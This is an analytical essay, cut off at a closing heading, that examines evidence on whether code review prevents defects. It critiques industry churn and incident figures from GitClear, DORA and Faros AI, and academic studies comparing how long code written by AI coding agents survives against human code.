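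Three new measures improved the prediction of which components had defects. Components had fewer defects if more of their code was Sony's own work, and if developers had revised the changes more during review. They had more defects if authors were often the only people who tested their changes. Most of the improvement came from the share of in-house code. Given one component with a defect and one without, a model with no review measures rated the defective one as riskier about 81% of the time. Adding the share of in-house code raised this to 83%, and adding the other two measures raised it to 84%.

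Shimagaki and colleagues treat the in-house share as a measure of review coverage, because Sony's engineers didn't review suppliers' commits one by one. This reasoning seems weak, because code from outside also had different authors and test environments, and Sony's developers found it harder to understand. However, of the 20 senior developers who gave an opinion on the researchers' interpretation, 15 agreed with it.

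The interviews are more useful because they explain why the older measures failed. One software architect said he reviewed changes in order of his team's priorities, so a small, unimportant one might wait a long time. All 25 senior engineers in a follow-up survey agreed that this could make review times meaningless. Another architect said colleagues met regularly to go through changes face to face in Japanese, which was easier than typing comments into Gerrit. A change that several people had discussed for half an hour might therefore look the same in the records as one that nobody had read.

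Measurement errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker, so the Sony results are poor evidence that careful review doesn't prevent defects. They strongly suggest, though, that comment counts and elapsed times were a poor guide to how careful a review at Sony had been.

### Confounding by difficulty

Sensible teams give risky changes more scrutiny, and risky changes also cause more errors later. This *confounding by difficulty* makes careful review look less effective than it is, or even harmful, and a perfect measure of care would not remove it.

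Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a year. Before review, the 800 simple changes have 5 errors per 100 changes, and the 200 risky ones have 50 per 100. A careful review catches 60% of the errors, and a light one catches 20%. The team gives careful reviews to 180 of the risky changes and 100 of the simple ones, and light reviews to the rest. For simplicity, assume that users eventually run into every missed error and that developers trace each one to the change that caused it.

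| | Careful review | Light review |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 2 escapes in 100 changes (2 per 100) | 28 escapes in 700 changes (4 per 100) |
| Risky changes | 36 escapes in 180 changes (20 per 100) | 8 escapes in 20 changes (40 per 100) |
| All changes | 38 escapes in 280 changes (13.6 per 100) | 36 escapes in 720 changes (5 per 100) |

Careful review halves the escape rate for both simple and risky changes. Yet in the totals in the bottom row, the escape rate is nearly three times as high for careful review as for skimming. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it could lead a manager who saw only the totals to reward the reviewers who skimmed.

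The manager can correct for this by comparing changes of similar risk, which requires knowing which changes were risky. The team would have had 56 escaped defects if it had reviewed all 1,000 changes carefully, and 112 if it had reviewed them all lightly.

The same pattern appears in real data from Chrome 39, where Krutauz and colleagues estimated that a directory with 36 or more reviews had a 69.8% chance of a post-release defect, against 18.3% for one with fewer than ten. Chrome requires a review of every change, so directories with more reviews are largely those with more changes, and therefore more opportunities for error. This is a more plausible explanation than reviews causing defects. Difficulty may also contribute, if developers keep returning to the parts of the program that are hardest to get right.

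The regressions in all these studies are meant to compare changes of similar risk, but they do so only to the extent that size, earlier defects and the other measures capture what makes a change risky. A reviewer may slow down because the author admitted being unsure about a function, or because the code handles payments. If the researchers haven't measured these reasons for caution, more careful review will still seem to be associated with more defects.

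Other influences can make review look *more* effective than it is. The Qt 5.0.0 components with the most defects included nine from QtSerialPort, none of which had more than 10% of its changes reviewed. Developers had started QtSerialPort before Qt adopted Gerrit, and had built many of its basic features in an area of the project with lax review rules. We can't tell from the data whether the lack of review caused the defects or whether young, experimental code would have had more of them anyway. Similarly, developers who avoid review may also skip tests. Shimagaki and colleagues cite research by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed code. That difference could come from review, from the habits of those who avoid it, or from both.

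We can't tell from studies of project histories how many later defects a more thorough review prevents. Experiments with planted errors show much more clearly that reviewers find many errors when they look for them. The results for super reviews at Mozilla and for discussion in Qt and ITK are at least consistent with some of this benefit reaching the released product.

The same problem affects individual reviewers. Suppose the developer who approved forty pull requests in a day read the ten hardest closely and barely looked at the other thirty. The three that needed repair could easily all be among the ten. Anyone who took the repairs as a sign of nominal review would then misjudge three approvals that followed a close reading and miss the thirty that didn't.

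### Improvements that later errors do not record

Reviewers also spend much of their effort on problems that would never have become escapes. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial code reviews and 371 from 23 reviews of students' code. About 75% were evolvability defects, which don't affect the program's visible behavior but make the code harder to understand or change. Examples include duplicated code, overlong functions, and names or comments that don't explain what the code does.

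The share of evolvability defects depends on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius included anything that the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. A team that recorded only failures of the running program would have found no evolvability defects. Earlier studies that also counted broadly had similar results. In one by Siy and Votta, 60% of findings were evolvability defects, 18% were faults that would make the system fail, and 22% were false alarms. Evolvability defects made up 77% of the findings that weren't false alarms. O'Neill reported that 85% of the defects found in more than 3,000 inspections didn't affect execution, although Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that the report describes its methods only vaguely.

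This greatly weakens the connection between a reviewer's work and the escape rate. Suppose a reviewer has 20 problems corrected in a batch of changes, and 15 of them are evolvability defects. If she had approved the batch without reading it, users could have encountered only five more errors. If half of those were found and developers traced 80% of them to the right change, as in the earlier examples, the team would have recorded only two more escapes, even though all 20 corrections may have been worthwhile.

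The other 15 corrections can save a good deal of money. Mäntylä and Lassenius describe an experiment by Bandi and colleagues that used two versions of a system, which did the same things but were not equally well structured. Adding features to the poorly structured version took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. The benefit depends on how long people keep working on the code, so better names may help a lot in a product with ten years of development ahead of it but not in a script that nobody will ever edit.

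Evolvability defects that reviewers neglect may eventually contribute to escapes too, but the wrong reviewer will usually get the blame. Suppose a reviewer approves a function that works correctly but is confusing, and a year later a colleague misunderstands it and introduces a bug. Tracing the bug fix will lead to the colleague's change and whoever approved that change.

Reviewers also learn the code by reading it, and pass on what they know to its authors. Krutauz and colleagues cite interviews with developers at Microsoft and in open-source projects who valued review for spreading knowledge and discussing alternative solutions, as well as for finding defects. An engineer at Sony Mobile said in-house code was much easier to work with because he could talk to the people who wrote it. A team whose members approve each other's work without reading it would gradually lose this shared knowledge,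 and might not notice until one of the few people who understood a module had left.

Reviewers look for many kinds of problems, which is also why a long list of comments is weak evidence of a high catch rate. A reviewer can read every line, improve the names, remove the duplicated code and still miss the one fault that crashes the program. The reviewer would have failed to find that fault, but it would be wrong to conclude from the escape that nobody had read the code.

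## What do GitClear's churn figures and other industry data show?

Much of the public argument about code newer than that in the Qt, Chrome and Mozilla studies relies on figures from companies that sell software for measuring development teams. These companies can analyse many customers' repositories at once, so their samples are usually very large. The best-known finding, from GitClear, is that churn has risen since AI assistants became popular. This does not necessarily mean that reviewers are letting more bad code through.

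### How GitClear counts churn

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) analysed 153 million changed lines of code written between January 2020 and December 2023. Harding is GitClear's chief executive and Kloster its chief technology officer. About two-thirds of GitClear's data came from companies that agreed to share it anonymously, and the rest came from open-source projects.

Most tools treat every changed line as either an addition or a deletion. GitClear sorts changed lines into seven categories and discards one of them, "no-op" lines, such as those where only the spacing changed.

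| Category | What it includes | Share of changed lines, 2020 | Share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | New lines | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Deleted | Lines removed and not put back for at least two weeks | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| Moved | Lines cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Copy/pasted | Identical lines that one commit puts in several files or functions | 8.3% | 10.5% |
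| Updated | Existing lines altered by about three words or fewer | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Find/replaced | The same text replaced in three or more places | 2.9% | 3.6% |

GitClear counts churn separately, and it overlaps with several of these categories. A line churns if a developer pushes it to the team's shared repository and then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. GitClear divides the number of churned lines by the number of changed lines.

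A line can fit GitClear's definition of churn before anyone has merged or even reviewed it. Developers usually push unfinished work to a branch, a separate version of the code, and open a pull request from there. If the reviewer asks for a rewrite and the author provides it within two weeks, the original lines fit the definition.

A careful reviewer can raise a team's churn. Suppose two developers each push 1,000 lines, 100 of them faulty. One reviewer reads closely and has all 100 faulty lines rewritten on the third day, before the merge. The other approves the change without reading it. The team rewrites 40 of the faulty lines over the next ten days and doesn't discover the other 60 until months later. By GitClear's rule, 100 lines churned in the first case and 40 in the second.

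Other companies define churn differently. minware's *Code Churn*, the documentation for a competing product, counts lines removed within 14 days of being merged into a main branch. Under that definition, the careful review in the example would have produced no churn, and the nominal review would have produced 40 lines. GitKraken (2026), which has partnered with GitClear on some research, has separate measures for code that developers modify soon after writing it and for follow-up work after a merge. Its documentation lists rushed reviews as a possible cause of churn, along with unclear goals and the limitations of AI-generated code.

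The two-week limit also means that churn can rise simply because people work faster. If a developer writes a rough version of a feature and replaces it in the third week, none of the replaced lines count as churn. If an AI agent helps her complete the same two steps in six days, all of them count, even though she ends up with the same code.

### The increase from 2020 to 2023

Harding and Kloster found that churn rose from 3.3% of changed lines in 2020 to 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023. They described churned lines as "either incomplete or erroneous" when the author pushed them. This description covers more than mistakes, because developers often push incomplete work on purpose, to back it up or show it to a colleague.

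Part of the increase in churn comes from the denominator, which counts moved lines as changed lines. Developers were moving much less code by 2023. Without moved lines in the denominator, churn would have risen from 4.4% to 6.7%, an increase of 50%, compared with 66% by GitClear's calculation.

The sample also grew, from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023. If the added repositories had more churn than the rest, the average would have risen without any team changing its habits. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If the repositories in the 2022 sample had produced the same number of lines in 2023, with the same 4.0% churn, the additional 12.4 million lines would have needed a churn rate of almost 11% to bring the average up to 5.5%. Some young projects may churn that much, but it would be remarkable for several hundred added repositories to average that rate.

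Harding and Kloster linked the increase to GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a developer types. They could not see which lines Copilot had written or who was using it, so they assumed that 0% of developers used it in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, based on a survey and GitHub's statements about its number of users. These assumed percentages had a correlation of 0.98 with churn, but that correlation is based on only four yearly figures. The calendar year alone had a correlation of 0.92 with churn over the same period, so almost anything that grew steadily in those years would have looked like a cause.

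The report's most dramatic claim was that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, double its level in 2021. To produce this forecast, Harding and Kloster had an OpenAI model fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Two points don't determine a quadratic curve, which needs at least three. Churn had risen by about 1.6 percentage points in a year, and the forecast adds the same amount again, as a straight line would. The model's answer included a warning that using two data points could lead to large errors.

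### Was churn 5.1% or 7.1% in 2025?

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the analysis to 211 million changed lines, from January 2020 to December 2024. Its abstract describes more short-term churn, a spike in duplicated blocks of code and a continued fall in moved lines. Larridin, a software vendor, cites this analysis to claim that churn rose from 3.3% before AI to 7.1% in 2025.

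The data ended in 2024, so the 7.1% figure for 2025 is at best a projection. GitClear's 2025 report did contain projections for that year, but 3.3% and 7.1% are also the first and last churn figures in the 2024 report, where 3.3% is the figure for 2020 and 7.1% is the forecast for 2024. Larridin, or its source, may have presented the old 2024 forecast as a figure for 2025.

GitClear's own figure for 2025 is 5.1%, from slides for an October 2025 talk, LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (LeadDev publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers). It covers only part of the year, but it is still a much better figure than 7.1%.

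Churn in 2022 was 3.3% in the slides but 4.0% in the 2024 report, probably because GitClear used a different set of repositories or revised its calculations. Comparing the 5.1% with the earlier series therefore doesn't show that churn fell after 2023. If the newer series is lower by the same proportion in every year, churn in 2023 would have been about 4.6%, and most of the increase between 2022 and 2025 would have happened in the first year, before coding agents were common.

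The fall in moved code affects this series even more than the earlier one. Moved lines fell from 20.6% of changes in 2022 to 6.9% in 2025. Churn rose by 55% as GitClear calculates it, but by about 32% if moved lines are excluded from the denominator.

More recent data suggest that churn has grown little since. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) described a study by GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Harding told LeadDev that churn had increased "only somewhat", and called this encouraging. The study also found 81% more duplicated code and 70% less moved code than before AI, and developers revised or removed code more than a year old 74% less often than in 2023. Code that hides errors, which can delay the discovery of an escape, increased by 47%.

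Apart from the hidden errors, these are mostly signs of declining maintainability. Reviewers could be letting more of these evolvability defects through without any rise in churn or escaped defects.

### Developers who use AI most

In late 2025, GitClear began to receive data on individual developers' AI use from the makers of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, used this data to compare 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. Harding grouped the weeks by how much the developer had used AI.

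GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* later summarised the result, reporting that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. These figures don't show whether AI users churn more relative to what they produce. Their churn per unit of durable code would be 2.25 times that of non-users if they produced 4 times as much durable code, but only 0.9 times if they produced 10 times as much.

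The weekly figures for each group resolve this. The rows per 100 points are calculated from the others.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Durable code (points of Diff Delta) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines per 100 points | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Colleagues' review time (minutes) | 133 | 416 | 482 |
| Review minutes per 100 points | 60 | 44 | 16 |

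Regular AI users had nine times the churn of non-users and about four times the durable code, so their churn per unit of durable code was about 2.3 times as high. Power users had 19 times the churn and 14 times the durable code, or 1.4 times as much churn per unit. The figure of 0.9 comes only from dividing the regular users' churn by the power users' output. Both groups therefore had more churn per unit than non-users, but power users had less than regular users. If AI use by itself raised churn per unit, one would expect the heaviest users to have the most, although Harding warns that there were few power users.

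These ratios still don't show what share of the code churned, because Diff Delta is a score, not a line count. According to GitClear's *A visual guide to Diff Delta*, a new line can earn up to 10 points, a deleted line up to 25 and an update to old code up to 30, while moved and copied lines earn nothing. Someone who mostly writes new code will therefore tend to have more churn per point than someone who updates old code, even if both rewrite the same share of their lines. GitClear also subtracts churned work from the score, so heavy churn raises the ratio both by adding churned lines and by reducing points.

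The regular users also committed about five times as often as non-users. GitClear's rule can count rewriting only if the earlier drafts were pushed, so a developer who pushes every draft can show more churn than one who does the same rewriting on her own computer and pushes only the finished version.

The main problem is that the groups consisted of different people. Harding thinks the heavy users were often senior engineers, who tend to be productive with or without AI. Many probably also worked at start-ups, where GitClear's median developer scores 89% more Diff Delta than at large companies. Developers may also use AI most in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build. To reduce these differences, Harding compared each developer's output with their own in the same week a year earlier. Regular users' output had risen by 25%, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users.

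The 25% refers to output, so we don't know how much the same developers' churn changed. But if most of the gap in output comes from who the regular users are, much of the gap in churn could easily come from that too. For instance, Harding says senior engineers and start-ups both habitually build prototypes, which involves throwing away a lot of code.

### From rising churn to weaker review

Anyone who takes these figures as evidence of weaker review relies on five claims: churn rose, AI caused the rise, the rewritten lines contained errors, the errors were still there when a reviewer approved the code, and a more careful review would have caught them.

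GitClear's data support the claim that churn rose, at least in the repositories it analysed, but only weakly support the claim that AI was the cause. In 2024, GitClear didn't know who was using AI. By early 2026 it knew how much particular developers used AI each week, but not whether AI wrote the lines that churned. A regular user may have written those lines by hand and had AI write the ones that lasted. The later study with GitKraken measured AI use more directly, by commit, and classed a quarter of all commits as AI-assisted.

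Churned lines didn't necessarily contain errors either. Harding now accepts this and writes that churn is "far from an 'unalloyed signal of bad code'". He cites indecision about what a product should do as one cause. GitClear's churn count doesn't separate bug fixes from changes of plan. Academic studies of AI-written code have since tried to make that distinction by examining why developers modified the code. Harding lists the relationship between churn and defects as a question for future research.

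The fourth claim doesn't hold for churn that happens before approval. GitClear's published figures don't separate churn before a merge from churn after it, so we can't tell how much of it that is. Harding seems to believe the amount is considerable among heavy AI users. He suggests that senior developers polish the AI's code "via heavy churn" until it is good enough, and only then submit it for review. If he is right, most of their churn reflects care taken before the review and can't be used to judge the reviewer.

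GitClear has limited data on review itself. Its *Product Reference Documentation* lists statistics on the number of reviews, their duration, the comments on each pull request and the pull requests that nobody reviewed. The slides from 2025 report that the average review time for a pull request rose from 33.5 minutes in 2022 to 41.0 minutes in 2025. This seems to contradict the idea that review weakened while churn rose, unless pull requests also grew by more than 22%, in which case reviewers spent less time on each line.

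The January 2026 comparison gives more reason for concern. Colleagues spent 60 minutes reviewing every 100 points of work by non-users, 44 minutes for regular users and 16 for power users. Harding interprets the lower figures as a benefit, a sign that the code was in good shape when it reached review. Reviewers may also have read less closely because there was too much to read or because they trusted a senior colleague. Harding mentions that senior engineers push code with less review from others. GitClear would need to know how many errors reviewers missed to tell these explanations apart. Harding says the company intends to study whether the lower review time leads to more defects.

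### DORA's failed deployments

DORA, a research programme at Google, publishes a yearly report on how teams build and release software. Two of its measures come closer to counting escapes than churn does. The *change failure rate* is the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that cause a failure needing immediate repair. The *rework rate* is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made only to fix a problem users had met. DORA combines the two into a measure of instability. Harding and Kloster predicted in January 2024 that rising churn would soon raise the change failure rate.

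DORA did find more instability that year. LeadDev reports this as 7.2% more instability for every 25% increase in AI use. GitClear has restated it as 8% more defects in its 2025 notes and as "roughly 15%" higher defect rates in Harding's January 2026 report. DORA's measures count failed and unplanned deployments, not defects, so LeadDev's version is the better one to use. The effect is modest, since if it applied equally to both measures, a team with a 10% change failure rate would go to about 10.7% with a 25% increase in AI use.

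Later research also links AI use to instability. GitClear's list of studies puts DORA's 2025 estimate of AI's effect on instability at 0.1, compared with 0.17 for its effect on individual effectiveness. These figures are presumably in standard deviations, which would make both effects small. LeadDev reports that DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on investment in AI found the same link.

These are associations in survey answers, and they don't show whether review got worse. The measures are also calculated per deployment, and one deployment can contain many approved changes. Suppose 2% of a team's changes cause a failure, each independently. If the team releases five changes at a time, about 10% of its deployments will fail. If AI helps it write code faster and it starts releasing ten at a time, about 18% will fail, even though its reviewers let through the same share of bad changes.

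Survey answers about quality can also move in opposite directions. Engineering Enablement, a newsletter on developer productivity, reports figures from more than 500 companies for the first half of 2026. Between the first and second quarters, developers' ratings of how easily they could understand and modify the code improved by 3.8%, while their confidence that their changes wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1%.

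### Faros AI's incident figures

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), by Faros AI, which sells a platform for managing software engineering, uses records from customers' systems rather than surveys. It covers two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros AI compared the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did. It found that incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in the quarters with the most AI users, and that merges without any review, by a person or an AI agent, were 31.3% higher.

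AI use grew over the period, so the quarters with high use were probably mostly the later ones. Anything else that changed in those two years, such as better recording of incidents, would therefore look like an effect of AI. Faros AI also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures that stayed flat are missing.

Faros AI defines churn as the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added, for merged code. By this measure, churn rose by 861%. Deleted lines of any age are included, so removing a module written ten years ago raises Faros AI's churn but not GitClear's. Both measures probably include a change to a line merged the day before.

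GitClear's data show how much the two measures can differ. Developers in its sample deleted about 0.50 lines for every line they added in both 2020 and 2023, and the slides give a ratio of 0.49 for both 2022 and 2025. This ratio, which is close to Faros AI's measure, barely changed, while GitClear's own churn rose by more than half. The comparison isn't exact, because GitClear counts moved lines separately and includes unmerged code. Still, a team that started at GitClear's ratio and saw a 9.6-fold increase would delete almost five lines for every one it added, and would soon run out of code. Either the teams in Faros AI's data started with a far lower ratio, or a few extreme teams pulled up the average.

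Faros AI offers three possible explanations for the 861% figure, all consistent with its data: developers accept AI code quickly and soon have to replace it, AI makes it practical to clear out old systems, or developers return sooner to code they were never happy with. Only the first involves code that a reviewer arguably should have stopped.

The figure for incidents per pull request is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The discrepancy probably arose because Faros AI averaged the percentage changes of individual teams, which gives great weight to teams that started with very few incidents.

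For example, two teams might each merge 1,000 pull requests in both periods. One goes from 1 incident to 8, an increase of 700%, and the other goes from 10 to 8, a decrease of 20%. The average change is a 340% increase, but the teams' combined incidents rise from 11 to 16, an increase of only 45%.

If we use the monthly figure instead, and assume that teams stayed the same size, incidents per merged pull request rose by about 36%. Pull requests also became 51.3% larger on average, so with the increase in merges, developers were merging roughly 76% more changed lines while incidents rose by 58%. On this rough calculation, incidents per changed line didn't rise. Faros AI says it intends to examine whether the increase in bugs and incidents persists after accounting for pull request size.

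### Did missing review cause the incidents?

Faros AI reports increases in unreviewed code and in incidents as separate trends, and doesn't trace the incidents to unreviewed pull requests. Both increases could result from the same pressure, as when a team with too much to do merges small changes unreviewed and also overloads a server.

The growth in unreviewed merges could not by itself have produced anything close to a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request. Suppose that unreviewed pull requests caused every incident before AI, and that each remained just as likely to cause one afterwards. If their share of all merges rose by 31.3%, incidents per pull request would also rise by 31.3%. The increase would be smaller if reviewed changes caused some of the incidents, as they surely did. The growth in unreviewed merges could have contributed a good part of a 36% increase, but only if unreviewed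 changes had been causing most of the incidents from the start.

Review may have become weaker in the pull requests that people did review. Comments per pull request rose by 25%, but pull requests grew in size by 51.3%, so comments per changed line fell by about 17%. AI agents, which tend to comment at length, were by then reviewing a quarter of pull requests, so people's comments per changed line probably fell further. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, but, as at Sony Mobile, pull requests may have spent much of that time waiting for someone to look at them.

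Faros AI concludes that the decline in quality is "an authoring problem, not a review problem". In terms of the earlier formula, it attributes the additional incidents to a rise in *D* rather than a fall in the catch rate *c*, but it has no independent estimate of either. Its own figures on unreviewed merges and comments give some reason to think that *D* rose and *c* fell.

Faros AI's conclusion also suits its business. It calls tightening review the wrong response and recommends better guidance for AI agents while they write code, and it sells tools to monitor engineering work and enforce rules for how it is done. GitClear sells reports on how AI use affects code quality, speed and output per dollar, and Harding and Kloster ended their paper by recommending tools like these to managers. Both companies gain if customers believe that AI is changing their code in ways they can't see without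 measuring it.

This doesn't make their figures wrong, and GitClear has also published results that favour AI, including the extra test code that heavy users write. But most of the code analysed belongs to customers, so outsiders can't repeat the analyses. GitClear's 2024 report did include yearly totals, so readers can recalculate churn without moved lines. Faros AI gives only percentage changes for incidents and unreviewed merges. An increase of 31.3% could mean that unreviewed merges went from 1% of the total to 1.3%, or from 30% to 39%.

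## Does code from AI agents need fixing sooner than human code?

Academic researchers have studied agents' code in public repositories, so outsiders can check much of the research. Most of these studies use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five AI coding agents (Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin) opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. In this section, *agent code* means code in pull requests that the records attribute to an agent. Researchers can follow the merged pull requests to see what later happened to agent code and compare it with people's code in the same projects.

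The studies use three outcomes: whether anyone modified the code for any reason, whether anyone had to fix it, and whether anyone reverted it or traced a bug to it. Most of the data are on agents from 2025, and developers have since moved to newer versions, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

### Do developers modify agent code sooner?

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested a worry raised by GitClear's churn figures, that developers merge agent code quickly and soon have to replace it. They tracked each line that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, from the merge until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Just over half of the pull requests came from agents. They left out third-party libraries and build output, which projects often regenerate in bulk.

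The comparison is a *hazard ratio*, the rate at which developers modify agent lines at any moment divided by the rate for human lines. If developers change 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a given day, a ratio of 0.8 means they change 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer.

At any moment, developers were about 17% less likely to modify an agent's line than a person's line in the same repository (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference came from the four agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, for which the ratio was 0.76. Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer that takes whole tasks, had a ratio of 0.95, too close to 1 to count as a difference.

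These ratios count each pull request once, however many lines it added. To explain why, Rahman and colleagues imagine a repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever touches. Developers modified 91% of the human code if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. The 1% figure better describes a typical pull request, while the 91% figure better describes the code as a whole. When the researchers counted every line equally in their real data, agent code no longer lasted significantly longer than human code.

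The researchers also checked whether agents had really written the code. In a random sample of 325 agent pull requests, the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9%, and a person had made all the substantive changes in 6.2%.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

Because other teams had reached different answers to similar questions, the three researchers reanalyzed the same code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026). They varied nine choices that such a study has to make, and ran 88 analyses using different combinations of the choices that affect estimates of how long code lasts. For instance, they gave equal weight to each line, each block of lines or each pull request, and compared agent code with human code from either all the repositories or only the same repository.

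Some measurement choices change the results a great deal. A program that tracks lines by line number, as several earlier studies did, recorded about twice as many modifications as one that recognises a line after it moves. When the first author checked a sample by hand, only about 36% of the modifications recorded by the line-number program were real. Keeping libraries and build output in the data raised the share of human lines that developers modified from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one large file that a project had regenerated. This made agent code look far more durable than human code, with a hazard ratio of about 0.4 instead of 0.9.

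For the four supervised agents, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Of the 44 analyses, 24 found that agent code lasted longer, 19 found no clear difference, and one, which combined blocks of lines with the unreliable line-number method, found that developers modified it sooner. Copilot accounts for much of this result. In the 53 repositories with both Copilot and human code, Copilot's hazard ratio was 0.65, while the confidence intervals for the other three agents all included 1. Claude Code had only 31 pull requests in the data and an interval of 0.14 to 1.95, so the study provides almost no evidence about it.

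### Why the verdict on Devin changed

The other 44 analyses concerned Devin, and their results depended heavily on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. The table shows the number of analyses in which Devin's code lasted longer than human code, showed no clear difference, or changed sooner.

| Assumption about the lines | All repositories: longer / no difference / sooner | Same repository: longer / no difference / sooner |
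|---|---|---|
| Every line is independent | 5 / 2 / 15 | 11 / 4 / 7 |
| Lines in one pull request may change together | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 20 / 1 |
| Lines in one repository may change together | 1 / 18 / 3 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

There is reason for caution about the first row. In the comparisons within repositories, Devin's code lasted significantly longer than human code in 11 analyses and for a significantly shorter time in 7, and these results can't both hold for Devin's code in general.

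Lines of code are not independent. One commit in the data restyled 128 lines of Devin's code so that a failing automated check would pass. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this single decision about code style as 128 separate pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

To correct for this, statisticians *cluster* the errors by repository, which allows for lines in the same project changing together. Clustering leaves the hazard ratio unchanged but widens its confidence interval. Across all repositories, with every line counted equally, Devin's ratio was 0.90. If the lines were independent, the interval would run from 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts slightly longer. With clustering, it runs from 0.43 to 1.89. Clustering also meant that 12 of the 15 analyses that had found Devin's code changing sooner no longer showed a clear difference.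 The three that still did all counted blocks of lines.

Rahman and colleagues also tested how many "sooner" verdicts could arise by chance. They shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. At least 15 "sooner" verdicts appeared in about 9% of the shuffles when the analyses treated lines as independent, and at least three appeared in 35% when the analyses accounted for clustering.

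Devin's estimate also depends on a single pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines make up about 42% of all the Devin lines in the data, and developers had modified only 4.8% of the pull request's lines by the end of 2025. Without that pull request, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42. Weighting pull requests equally gives 1.19, and weighting blocks of lines equally gives 1.56. Most of Devin's contributions were much smaller, and developers changed those sooner.

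Comparing code within the same repository is fairer, because some projects rewrite all their code more often than others. In these comparisons, the researchers found no difference in any of the 22 analyses once they clustered the standard errors. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and people's, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more. Devin's code may well need changing twice as often as human code, or half as often.

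### One modification in four fixes a defect

As with churn, only some modifications involve an error. Rahman and colleagues sorted the 5,303 commits that first modified the lines in their study according to each commit's main purpose, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature.

Many earlier studies sorted commits with rules that look for words such as "fix" in the commit's description. These rules can mislabel a commit like the one that restyled Devin's 128 lines, which changed only the style but has a description that begins with "fix". The researchers tried such rules and also gave each commit to three large language models, then compared the results with 618 commits that the first author had sorted by hand. The models agreed with the hand labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the rules did much worse.

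The rules classified 31% to 36% of commits as defect fixes, depending on who had written the original code. The models classified fewer as fixes. After the researchers used the hand-labelled commits to correct for the models' typical mistakes, the share was about a quarter for all three groups, at 24.0% for the supervised agents' code, 24.4% for Devin's and 23.6% for people's.

The result was slightly different in the hand-labelled commits alone, where fixes made up 28.1% of modifications to the supervised agents' code and 21.1% of modifications to human code. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it did not appear in the models' results for the thousands of commits not labelled by hand.

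Counting every modification as an escape would therefore give a total about four times too high. Even the remaining quarter of modifications includes some sound code, because a developer who fixes a fault in one function often has to adjust correct lines around it.

### Studies that seemed to disagree

Rahman and colleagues describe three other comparisons of agent and human code and tried each team's design on their own data.

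The most recent of these data come from Xia and Miller, who followed lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared code only within repositories and clustered the standard errors. Developers changed or removed agent code at about the same overall rate as human code (a hazard ratio of 1.11, which was not significant), but they changed it to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate. With the same design, Rahman and colleagues also found no overall difference, and whether agent code attracted more fixes depended on how they sorted the commits. Their reanalysis doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose sorting rules agreed with hand labels far better. But Xia and Miller's most worrying finding, the higher rate of defect fixes, still depends on sorting commits, which is the least robust step in such studies.

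Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasted longer than code from each of five agents, though the differences were small. They checked whether all the lines added by the first commit in each pull request were still intact after three days, one week and three weeks. This measure penalises large commits, because they have more lines that could change. The short follow-up periods may also have affected the result. In the reanalysis, developers had modified 9.6% of human lines, 11.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 11.8% of Devin's after 30 days, but by about two months the order had reversed. The 30-day gap could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as Popescu and colleagues' result.

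Kraishan measured churn by counting the commits that touched the most heavily changed file in each pull request over the next 90 days, then dividing by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had the least churn, Copilot and Cursor had less than people, and Codex and Devin had about as much as people. Dividing by lines changed favours large pull requests. If two pull requests each attract four later commits and one is twice the size of the other, the larger one has half the churn. The measure also counts later commits to the file that don't change any of the lines from the pull request.

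### Verified fixes within 30 days

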